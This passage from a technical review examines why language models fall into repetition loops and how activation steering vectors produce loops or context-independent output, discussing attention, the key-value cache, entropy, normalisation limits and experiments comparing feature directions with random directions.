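The lock conditions describe the effect of high probabilities, but not how the network produces them. Duan and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model by comparing the activation vectors of the same token, such as a sentence-opening "But", in successive copies of a loop. The vectors grew more alike with each copy, until their cosine similarity was nearly 1 and their lengths were almost equal. A linear classifier distinguished looping from normal states with over 99% accuracy.

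The attention pattern offers a partial explanation. The model attended mostly to the first few tokens of the context and to the most recent ones. The recent tokens normally contain new material, but in a loop they are copies of the same passage. Duan and colleagues found that attention to the repeated text kept increasing.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found a similar concentration of attention on the end of the text in smaller models. They also explain why the pattern can repeat exactly. Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which make an attention score depend on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. Let $s_{t,i}$ be the score that the token at position $t$ gives to the one at $i$. If the queries and keys recur every $P$ tokens, then

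$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

In each new copy, the attention heads therefore attend to the corresponding places in the previous copy and pass on nearly the same information as last time.

To test whether loops depend on this access to earlier copies, Xu, Wu and colleagues removed the copies from the key-value cache, where a model stores what its attention heads need from earlier tokens. When several signs of repetition appear together, their method keeps the start of the prompt, a thin sample of the older text and some recent tokens from outside the loop. On prompts designed to cause loops, the share of greedy outputs that looped fell from 100% to 1.3% in Qwen3-1.7B and to 1.7% in Llama-3.2-1B. This count includes only outputs that ran almost to the 2,500-token limit, so it may have missed shorter loops. Even so, the loops it counted clearly depended on text the model could still attend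 to. The same treatment could test whether a steered loop depends on copying.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, describe loops geometrically. They treat the model's log-probabilities for the next token as a point in a space with one dimension per vocabulary item, so a generated text becomes a path through that space. For a given distance $\varepsilon$, they compute the fraction $C(\varepsilon)$ of pairs of points on the path that are closer together than $\varepsilon$. The correlation dimension is the exponent $d$ in

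$$C(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{d}$$

If the points are spread evenly along a line, halving $\varepsilon$ halves the fraction $C$, so the dimension $d$ is 1. If they are spread evenly over a flat surface, halving $\varepsilon$ divides $C$ by four, so $d = 2$. In a perfect loop, the path keeps returning to the same few points, so $C$ stops changing at small distances and $d$ falls to zero.

In text generated by Qwen3-4B-Base, the dimension stayed stable during normal writing and dropped sharply as repetition set in. A drop is almost inevitable during an exact loop, since identical copies produce nearly identical predictions. The dimension also fell when the text reused templates or returned to the same ideas without repeating them word for word, and those drops are more informative.

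These points are the model's predictions, not its hidden states. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also examined the cached value vectors, which carry the information that attention heads copy. They looked for persistent directions, along which these vectors barely change from one token to the next. In one run, as the text collapsed, one persistent direction came to dominate in some layers. Weakening the most persistent directions throughout generation raised the share of texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7. Weakening random directions helped less, so the persistent ones probably contribute to the collapse.

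### Does a disturbed loop return?

An established loop has low entropy and is hard to leave, so "low-entropy attractor" seems a natural description. Duan and colleagues call it a closed attractor state, and Xu, Wu and colleagues call it a low-diversity attractor. The term "attractor" also implies that a system near that state tends to return to it after a small disturbance, which persistence alone does not show.

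Neither study demonstrates this return directly. Duan and colleagues observed loops without disturbing them. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues argue mathematically that small deviations die out if the model's update shrinks them, but they did not measure whether it does. Du and Tanaka-Ishii avoid the claim, noting that attractors are generally neither well defined nor directly observable in language models. Chen and Wang's survival product can't show whether the model returns to the loop, because it stops at the first deviation.

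A direct test would replace a few tokens in the middle of an established loop, let the model continue and record whether the same phrase returns. Repeating the test with longer replacements would show how many tokens must be replaced to break the loop. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes a similar gap in research on systems that feed a model's complete outputs back to it as inputs. Researchers had reported attractor-like behaviour in these systems but had not systematically measured how much outside text it takes to end it.

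Several experiments come close to testing how hard a loop is to leave. When Lee and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of each loop, the share of degenerate outputs fell by about 60%. Most loops interrupted this early evidently did not return, and the outputs that remained degenerate may have fallen into different loops. Xu, Liu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues (2021) gave a model its own repetitive sentences as context and sampled from its full vocabulary. The model recovered and wrote good text. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that one unusual token can be enough to break the loop, because the new sentence then no longer matches the earlier copies.

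Loops seem harder to leave the more times they have repeated. Sampling continually disturbs the output slightly, but in Mahaut and Franzon's experiments, loops mostly continued despite it when the prompt contained many copies of the repeated text. This is the best evidence that a loop is an attractor, but the researchers had written these loops into the prompt.

The cache experiment supports the same conclusion. *LoopGuard* intervened 4.8 times per output on average, mostly between tokens 800 and 1,300, or about once every hundred tokens. The models therefore started repeating again soon after it removed most of the copies from the cache. But the tasks were repetitive, such as correcting and expanding a draft again and again, and could have triggered a new loop each time. Recording whether the same words came back would distinguish a returning loop from a new one.

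### High confidence without repetition

The "low-entropy" half of the phrase describes established loops accurately, but low entropy alone doesn't cause them. Dividing every logit by the same temperature can make the entropy arbitrarily low or high, but it never changes which token ranks first, so greedy decoding produces the same output.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models repeatedly on the same 2,000 short passages of fiction until the models predicted them almost perfectly, which would normally count as severe overfitting. The models became much more confident on new text and much worse at predicting it, with perplexity rising from 13.1 to 103 in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet their greedy output became far less repetitive.

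| Llama 3.1 8B | Entropy | Average probability of top token | Type-token ratio | At least as good as the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy | 3.47 | 48.4% | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Original, top-p at 0.9 | 3.47 | 48.4% | 57.0% | 38.5% |
| Hyperfitted, greedy | 1.46 | 74.4% | 62.6% | 42.9% |

The entropy and probability columns come from each model's predictions on human-written text, before any sampling rule is applied. The type-token ratio covers the last 96 generated tokens and was 73.8% for human text. For the last column, human raters compared each continuation with what the original author wrote.

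The hyperfitted models were not simply copying their training passages. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a sequence of more than ten tokens with the training data, and blocking such sequences barely changed the ratings.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether hyperfitting merely sharpens a model's probabilities. They lowered the original TinyLlama's temperature to about 0.59 to match the hyperfitted version's entropy. The original still repeated 60% of its two-word sequences, compared with 14% for the hyperfitted model. This comparison adds little if both models decoded greedily, as the description implies, because temperature could not have changed the output. More usefully, they found that the hyperfitted model preferred a different token from the original in 43% of steps. Adding a fixed bonus to the tokens that hyperfitting most often promoted did not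 reproduce the improvement and damaged the text. Hyperfitting evidently changes which token ranks first in a way that depends on context.

Ordinary chat models also combine high confidence with varied text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own replies, compared with 1.74 on web text. At 0.02 nats, the most likely token has a probability of roughly 0.997 if only one other token is possible, so top-p sampling at 0.9 would always choose it. Normal replies contain many such steps, but the chosen token usually moves the text forward, whereas in a loop it leads back to earlier text.

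Keeping entropy from falling doesn't reliably prevent collapse either. Du and Tanaka-Ishii adjusted the temperature at every step to keep the entropy constant among the 50 most probable tokens. At 1 nat, no token can have a probability above about 0.85, so top-p sampling at 0.9 always leaves at least two tokens to choose from. By their geometric measure, about 95% of the texts still collapsed. Exact loops were less common at higher entropies, where the model tended to reuse templates or ideas instead. Lower entropy makes loops more likely in an ordinary model because it gives more weight to the leading token, which is often a repetition.

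### How surprise affects entropy

The low entropy of a loop may also help to maintain itself, through a mechanism separate from copying. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how a model's confidence changes after it reads a token that it did or didn't expect. The surprise $S$ of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model samples from its own predictions, the average surprise equals the entropy $H$. The researchers added single tokens of varying surprise to fixed contexts and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The relation was approximately linear:

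$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The next prediction became more confident after a token that was less surprising than expected, and less confident after one that was more surprising. The slope $a$ was similar for chat replies and web text. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

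For a completely predictable token, $S = 0$ and the first term equals $-a$. If $a$ were 0.3 and $\beta$ zero, each such token would lower the entropy by 30%, and ten in a row would reduce it to about 3% of its starting value. These figures are invented and the equation describes a single step, but entropy also fell over longer texts at low temperatures, even in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. At a temperature of 1, that model's entropy stayed roughly constant.

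To find out whether the model represents surprise internally, Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped its hidden states by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve in activation space. They steered the first 40 of the model's 80 layers towards different points on this curve. Steering towards low surprise lowered the output's entropy, and steering towards high surprise raised it. Steering along a similar curve for entropy had little effect. The model therefore seems to use its representation of surprise to adjust its confidence, although the researchers don't know how.

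They did not study loops, but this mechanism may help sustain them. Almost every token in a loop is unsurprising, so the mechanism would make the model still more confident. It would strengthen whichever token was already most likely, which in a loop is the next token of the repeated phrase, whereas induction heads favour the token that followed last time. Steering towards high surprise during a loop would test whether the mechanism matters. If it does, the loop should become easier to leave even though all the earlier copies remain in the context.

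The same representation could complicate steering experiments, because a vector built for an unrelated concept may happen to point partly towards low surprise. At high strength, such a vector would reduce the entropy directly. For this reason alone, two vectors of equal length could differ in how readily they cause loops, even if neither promotes a particular word.

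## How strong steering makes the next word independent of the context

Ordinary loops rely heavily on copying earlier text. A strong steering vector could cause repetition without copying, because it can leave the context with almost no influence on the next word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) worked out how this happens, starting with a simplified model that they could solve exactly, and then turned to real transformers.

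### Why most words rise and then fall

In the simplified model, each context $c$ has its own vector $h_c$, which training can set freely, and there are no layers or attention heads. A matrix $W$ with one row per token converts the vector into logits, $Wh_c$. The vocabulary consists of separate groups of tokens that stand for concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters. Every context contains tokens from only one group, and each token is more likely after a context from its own group. For example, an "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". The theory assumes the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

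The steering vector is the average $h_c$ over contexts that express the target concept, minus the average over an equal number that don't. Each token $z$ then has a fixed log-odds $M(z)$: its average log-probability after the first set of contexts minus its average after the second. Steering multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the result:

$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

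Suppose a model is writing a soup recipe and a vector for bridges has log-odds of 2 for "bridge", 1 for "river", 0 for "the" and −1 for "soup". The numbers are invented.

| Strength | bridge | river | the | soup | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.64 |
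| 4 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.90 |

The last column weights each word's log-odds by its current probability. With $\bar M(\alpha)$ for this average, the probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\bigl(M(z) - \bar M(\alpha)\bigr)$$

As steering strength increases, a word becomes more likely while its log-odds are above the average and less likely once the average exceeds them. The average always rises, because its rate of change is the variance of the log-odds. "The" therefore peaks in probability before strength 1, and "river" at about 2. "Bridge" has the highest log-odds, so it keeps rising, while "soup" has the lowest and falls from the start.

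Words in the target concept always reach their peak probability at a higher steering strength than other words. Useful steering therefore lies in the range of strengths where unrelated words are becoming less likely but several concept words still share the probability. As strength increases, the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising here from 0.05 to 0.21, 0.58, 0.89 and 0.98. This fits the sudden appearance of the target concept in steering experiments.

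The peaks also shift with the context, so one strength will not suit every prompt. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the differences between prompts are partly unpredictable. An estimated vector deviates from the ideal direction for any one prompt, and we can't tell from the vector alone whether the deviation will promote or suppress the concept.

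### The cost of weak steering

Cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts real text. For small strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering raises it by approximately

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_c \pi_c \,\mathrm{Var}_c(M)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the frequency of context $c$ and $\mathrm{Var}_c(M)$ is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered probabilities. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and the curve is flat at its minimum. In the soup example the variance is 0.36. If every context were like this one, a strength of 0.1 would cost 0.002 nats per token and a strength of 0.2 four times as much.

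For a model that has learned its data perfectly, weak steering therefore always raises the loss on human-written text, but only slightly. A real model has not learned its data perfectly, so a small linear term could remain, and some vectors could by chance even improve its predictions slightly. Because the loss is measured on text that people wrote, a confident repetition loop cannot lower it, though it can lower the perplexity of the model's own output.

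As the steering strength grows without limit, the simplified model gives all the probability to the token with the highest log-odds. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise the residual stream.

### The limit in a real transformer

With $R(\alpha)$ for everything that the layers after the steered one add to the stream, the final logits are

$$y(\alpha) = W\,\mathrm{LN}\bigl(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\bigr)$$

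$W$ is now the unembedding matrix, which converts the normalised stream into one logit per token. Each later component also receives a normalised input, so its output stays within fixed bounds however large $\alpha$ becomes. $R(\alpha)$ therefore remains bounded too, and $h$ does not change at all. Only $\alpha v$ keeps growing, so the direction of the sum approaches the direction of $v$. The final normalisation discards the length, which gives Proposition 4.1 of the paper:

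$$y(\alpha) \to W\,\mathrm{LN}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so with enough steering, a request for a soup recipe and a question about tax law lead to the same probabilities for the next token.

Normalisation keeps the later layers from producing a response large enough to cancel the steering vector. It also stops the logits from growing with $\alpha$, so the probabilities settle at fixed values, and several tokens can keep non-negligible probability.

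The proposition assumes a nonzero steering vector at every token position. For a single prediction, the argument only requires a vector at the latest position, because earlier positions contribute through attention, whose output is bounded. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall of token probabilities when they steered only the last token. A position without a vector has no term that grows with steering strength, so the limit does not apply. The limit can therefore explain a whole loop only if steering continues for each new token. It cannot explain a loop that follows a single early addition or persists after steering has stopped.

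### An example in two dimensions

A two-dimensional residual stream with no later layers can show how steering weakens the context's influence. One context puts the stream at (3, 0) and another at (−3, 0). The steering vector is (0, 1). The vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors A = (2, 0), B = (−2, 0) and C = (0, 2). Normalisation rescales every state to length 1.414, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised state.

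Without steering, the first context becomes (1.414, 0) after normalisation. The logits of A, B and C are 2.83, −2.83 and 0, so A has a probability of 0.94. At strength 30 the state is (3, 30), which normalisation shrinks to (0.14, 1.41). The logits are then 0.28, −0.28 and 2.81, so C has a probability of 0.89.

| Strength | A | B | C | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.941 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.34 |
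| 1 | 0.853 | 0.004 | 0.143 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.495 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.025 | 0.848 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.889 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.894 | 0.59 |

The table shows the first context. In the second, A and B swap places and C stays the same.

The vector does not promote B, yet B becomes about twelve times as likely as the strength rises from 0 to 30, because normalisation shrinks the part of the stream that made B unlikely. Without normalisation, the logits at strength 30 would be 6, −6 and 60, and C would have nearly all the probability.

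Greedy decoding selects C in both contexts at any strength above 3. At strength 10, A is still five times as likely after the first context as after the second. The greedy output can therefore stop depending on the context at a much lower strength than the probabilities do.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each of 12 concepts, they built a difference vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that either expressed the opposite or were written by the model from an empty prompt.

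As steering strength increased in the middle and late layers, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell, as predicted, while a few kept rising. The table lists some of the ten most probable tokens at strength 200.

| Steered concept | Probable next tokens at strength 200 |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, laughter |
| Evil | destruction, terror, deadly |
| Mathematics | algebra, geometric, Pythagorean |
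| Apathy | okay, yeah, probably |
| Lying | absurd, thieves, truth |

Some vocabularies split these words, and then a fragment such as "happ" dominated, much as "E" did under the Eiffel Tower vector.

The winning tokens were less related to the concept when steering began in an early layer. At a strength of −200 in the middle layers, none of the tracked tokens were related to it. This makes it more plausible that the vector itself caused the run of "and" when Braun and colleagues steered Llama 1B away from toxicity.

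On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. This would happen if the predictions ignored the context, but also if they still depended on it and had stopped changing with strength. Comparing the next-word probabilities after many different prompts at the same strength would be a more direct test.

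The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept appeared in each completion. The judge accepted any related word, even in nonsense, so a loop of "happiness" counted as joy. Plotted against strength, the concept's frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but some curves dipped partway.

For certain layers and concepts, the dip occurred because a hyphen or a full stop became the most probable token over a range of strengths, and the output degenerated without expressing the concept. Another dip came from errors by the judge. When steered towards evil, Gemma 3 1B first produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter prompt removed much of this false early peak. The punctuation cases are more relevant to loops because they show that the token a vector makes most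 probable can change with strength. The same vector might cause a run of hyphens at one strength and a run of "terror" at another.

### What kind of loop the limit can explain

Proposition 4.1 concerns single predictions, so extending it to loops is an inference. If the probabilities are the same at every step, greedy decoding selects the same token every time, producing a loop with a cycle length of 1. Sampling instead draws each token independently from the same distribution, so a joy vector might produce "laughter happiness ecstatic happiness joyful".

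A phrase loop requires each token to depend on at least the one before it. To keep writing "over the bridge and", a model has to produce "the" after "over" and "bridge" after "the". Independent draws will almost never produce such a loop. If five words have a probability of 0.2 each, the chance that the next ten draws repeat a given ten-word phrase is about one in ten million.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that writing A takes the model to the second context and writing B or C takes it to the first. Without steering, greedy decoding produces an endless phrase loop, A B A B. At steering strengths above 3, the next token no longer depends on earlier text, so greedy decoding produces a single-token loop, C C C.

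Phrase loops in steered models therefore can't come from the strong-steering limit alone. Either the context still has enough influence for one token to lead to the next, or the model is mainly copying earlier text.

Long runs of one word also need explaining when the model samples. A word with a fixed probability must have a probability of 0.993 for an even chance of appearing 100 times in a row. Token C, at 0.894, would appear in runs of about 9.5 on average. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the probability of C to 0.966, so top-p sampling at 0.9 would choose it every time.

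In the limit of strong steering, the entropy of the next-word distribution is the same in every context, but it isn't necessarily low. It depends on how many token vectors align with $v$ and how closely. If several synonyms align equally well, they share the probability. In the example, the entropy is 0.59 bits with steering and 0.34 without.

Measuring the repeated word's probability at each copy can help identify what causes a loop. If strong steering has made the next word independent of the context, the probability should be the same at the hundredth copy as at the second, whereas self-reinforcement should make it rise as the copies accumulate. The runs of "E" in the Eiffel Tower sweep appeared at a temperature of 1, so either the vector alone made "E" extremely likely or the earlier copies raised its probability.

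### Turning the stream and lengthening it

Practical steering strengths can be far below the limit. In the Eiffel Tower sweep, the threshold was about half the typical length of the stream at the steered layer. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to the stream turns the stream by only 27 degrees, so it keeps most of its original direction. A vector as long as the stream turns it by 45 degrees, and a vector ten times as long as the stream turns it by 84 degrees.

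The same addition also makes the stream longer, by 12% in the first case and 41% in the second. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two changes. They replaced a state of length $r$ with

$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,w\right)$$

Here $s$ is the steering direction and $w$ is the direction of the rest of the original state, both with length 1. The number $\gamma$ is the cosine of the angle between the new state and $s$, so it sets how far the state turns, and $\beta$ sets the state's new length relative to its old one. The experiments steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, three quarters of the way through their layers.

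Concepts were encoded in the angle of the hidden states rather than their length. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear classifier using the hidden states separated positive from negative film reviews in the SST-2 dataset with 92.5% accuracy, and with 92.4% after all the states were rescaled to length 1. Using only their lengths, it reached 53.4%, little better than guessing.

Length still affected how well the models predicted text. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.7, a strong turn, raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8 and changed measures of the steered behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Several newer steering methods keep the original length to protect text quality, but at high strength this was therefore not the safest choice.

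Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for information besides the concept. The network's structure suggests another possible explanation. Because of normalisation, the state's length doesn't affect what the next component receives, but a longer state has more weight relative to what the later layers add. If those layers respond badly to an unusual input, their output distorts a longer state less.

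Neither explanation accounts for all the results. For ordinary additive steering, shrinking the steered state back to its original length made little difference. One method that preserved length but turned every state by the same angle did much worse at high strengths, so how steering's effect varies across tokens also matters. These experiments measured perplexity on existing text and did not count loops, so they show how steering damages prediction but not whether that damage leads to repetition.

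Strong steering removes the context's influence on the next word by turning the residual stream vector. A large turn does this even if the vector keeps its original length, while stretching the vector without turning it would not. A longer steered vector is also harder for later layers to counteract. Srivastav found steering most fragile in the final layer, where no later layer can counteract it.

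The stream also grows with depth, as Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements show. A steering vector several times as long as the stream in a middle layer may therefore be no longer than what the later layers add, so reaching the exact limit in Proposition 4.1 may require enormous strengths. But the prediction can become independent of the context at lower strengths. If the vector dominates the stream at every position, each later layer receives nearly the same input for any prompt and should add nearly the same vector. The predicted token would then be the same for any prompt, though it might differ from the one in the limit.

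### Steered tokens in the cache

Steering also changes the key-value cache. All layers after the steered one store keys and values computed from the steered residual stream, and later tokens attend to them.

If the steering vector dominates every position, the stored keys become nearly identical and an induction head can no longer pick out the position to copy from, which could weaken the copying behind ordinary loops. In the earlier invented example with ten copies of a phrase, the loop's next token received 0.59 of the head's attention. With equal attention everywhere, its share would be 0.07, and the head would multiply the token's odds by 1.7 instead of 111. Very strong steering may therefore replace the ordinary looping mechanism instead of triggering it, while moderate steering leaves copying largely intact.

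Some work supports the idea that steering disturbs attention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue that steering vectors change how queries match keys and draw attention away from the tokens that matter most in the context. They consider this a primary reason why steering damages reasoning and retrieval. When *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edited a stored text directly, changing both keys and values at a strength of 1.0 reduced coherence to 27%, so the method steered only the values. But this drop may have a different cause, because keys, unlike values, also encode position, and the edit may have corrupted that information.

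Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, argue that the effects of ordinary steering compound. Each addition affects later layers and, through the cache, future tokens, so small changes can build up into over-steering. Their alternative edits the keys and values of one prompt token, then lets the model generate without further steering. Under greedy decoding, it was more accurate than ordinary steering in 19 of 24 comparisons on reasoning tests. The result supports their method, but accuracy does not measure whether steering compounded or how often the outputs looped. Normalisation also limits any compounding.

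A few steered tokens in the cache seem to have a limited effect without further steering. According to the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), steering only the first token harms quality less than steering every token, but the intended effect fades as the text continues. One steered token in the cache is therefore not enough to sustain the effect. A long steered passage may have a stronger effect because it fills the cache with steered entries.

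In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) let cache entries from steered tokens accumulate over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. With plain mean-difference vectors, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36% to 10%, a drop they attribute to repetition loops. With their own method, which removes variation shared with other concepts from the vector, the share fell only from 93% to 80%, so a cache full of steered tokens is not enough to cause collapse.

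The text of the conversation also accumulated, including any repetition in earlier replies, and the experiment used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty. Even an unsteered model could loop under these conditions. To separate the effect of the text from that of the steered cache, one could keep the text but recompute the cache without the vector before each new turn. If loops became rarer, the steered cache would be partly responsible.

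The same precaution applies to any test that switches steering off mid-loop. Unless the researcher also recomputes the cache, the stored keys and values still carry the vector's influence, so a loop that continues may still depend on the vector.

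## Whether loops depend on the steering direction or only on its size

Even a random steering vector should break the text if it is strong enough. At the lower strengths used in practice, loops might occur with any sufficiently large vector, or only with vectors in certain directions.

Random vectors should cause loops about as often as meaningful ones if steering only triggers ordinary loops, but much less often if steering works by promoting particular words. Earlier evidence supports both explanations. Activating random neurons produced many loops, but collapse is more common with some behaviours than with others, and it also depends on whether the model is steered towards or away from a given behaviour. Neither finding comes from vectors of equal size.

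### Pushes of equal size

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made that comparison in three small models. They steered with a single SAE feature, three features added together, or random directions, each at several strengths. Three of their six prompts invited the model to talk about its interests. The other three asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine, and the steps for changing a flat tyre. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.9.

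Equal strengths don't mean equal pushes when several features are added. Three vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other sum to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with three features at strength 200 therefore adds a vector of length 345, and the random vectors for comparison had that length too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also measured how much each push $p$ lengthened and turned the residual stream:

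$$\text{length ratio} = \frac{\lVert h+p \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{h \cdot (h+p)}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h+p \rVert}$$

In Gemma, the three features gave a ratio of 1.29 and a cosine of 0.81, and the random directions gave 1.24 and 0.81. Both conditions turned the stream by the same angle but in different directions. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic detector classed as degenerate. The Gemma and Llama figures cover only the practical prompts.

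| Model and sign of the push | Three features | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, positive | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, negative | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, positive | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative | 4.2% | 8.5% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that direction matters, comparing 21 of 36 answers with 2 of 120, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Reversing the sign of the three-feature vector leaves its length unchanged, but the rate falls from 58.3% to 2.8%. The words in the broken answers are also evidence that direction matters. The features' labels concerned AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans, and the soup recipe filled up with "human-made" and "human-created".

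In Llama, the random push had a length ratio of 1.74, which implies a vector roughly 1.4 times as long as the stream at a typical position. Even at that size, the detector flagged none of the 120 answers under the negative push and only three under the positive one. The Eiffel Tower vector seems to have made the same model produce gibberish at a smaller relative size, although it was applied in an earlier layer.

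Single features in Qwen differ just as much. At strength 1,000, a feature labelled "metaphysical questions" made 88.9% of answers degenerate, compared with 5.6% for a feature about humans creating art. At −1,000, the figures were 0% for the metaphysical feature and 6.9% for the art feature.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that coherence loss at matched geometry depends on the pattern of directions and not on magnitude. This holds between directions, but size clearly matters within one direction. With the three Gemma features, the detector flagged none of the practical answers at strength 100, 58.3% at 200 and all of them at 400. The results are consistent with every direction having a threshold, but at very different strengths. They come from few directions, since Gemma and Llama each had one set of three features and five random vectors, while Qwen had 50 random vectors.

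The thresholds may differ for a geometric reason. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given token's vector, and the best match among 150,000 tokens would reach only about 0.1. A concept vector can align much more closely with the words for its concept, so if it dominates the residual stream, a few words take most of the probability. A dominant random vector spreads the probability over many unrelated tokens, so sampling, which these experiments used, would produce varied nonsense rather than one repeated word. Greedy decoding could still loop, so random vectors may cause more loops there. The calculation also ignores the later layers, which may respond more strongly to directions that the model uses.

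### What the loop detector counted

The detector behind these percentages flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. It misses phrase loops and phrase recycling, and it counts very short answers that are not loops.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore checked their results with a second measure, the type-token ratio of the steered answers divided by that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. A value of 1 means normal word diversity.

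| Steering | Answers flagged | Word diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one feature at −200 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Gemma, three features at 200 | 58.3% | 0.40 |
| Llama, three features at 10 | 0% | 0.42 |
| Qwen, three features at 500 | 0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature at 1,000 | 2.1% | 0.16 |
| Qwen, three features at −1,000 | 30.6% | 0.95 |

The detector flagged none of the answers in the fourth row, although their diversity was about a third of normal. Each answer either repeated a five-word sequence or had a type-token ratio of 0.6 or less. Steering with another Qwen feature produced repeated words separated by commas. The type-token ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.09, but the detector flagged none of these answers because no word directly followed itself.

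Perplexity was no better as a safeguard. Under the unsteered model, the comma-separated text had only slightly higher perplexity than normal answers, while text in the disclaimer feature's new contemplative style had far higher perplexity. A perplexity filter would therefore have kept the repetition and rejected the change of style.

The audit strengthens the Gemma result, because a high flag rate together with low diversity suggests that most of the flagged answers were loops. It also changes how the Llama result should be interpreted. With a positive push, the detector flagged no answers under three features and 2.5% under random directions, but diversity was 0.42 under the features and 0.94 under random directions. The features did more damage than random directions with either sign, but the detector flagged that damage only when the push was negative.

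When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen by subtracting three features related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of real quantities. This placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 under random directions, and at least three of those six were false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)". This is the main contrast in Qwen. It shows that the kind of damage depends on direction, but not that loops do, because text with invented codes is not a loop.

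The comparison is inconclusive for loops in Qwen. The detector flagged answers steered in random directions more often, at 8.5% against 4.2%, but the 4.2% is only three answers. The detector also missed real loops, such as the phrase "high-pressure, and high-pressure", which was repeated in explanations of the car engine under three-feature steering and which none of the detector's rules covers.

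Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested five other sets of three Qwen features that were active in practical answers but had no special connection to introspective answers. The sum of each set had nearly the same length as the sum of the original three. At strength −500, none of the five sets produced placeholder text, and the detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of their answers. This looks like strong evidence that loops depend on direction.

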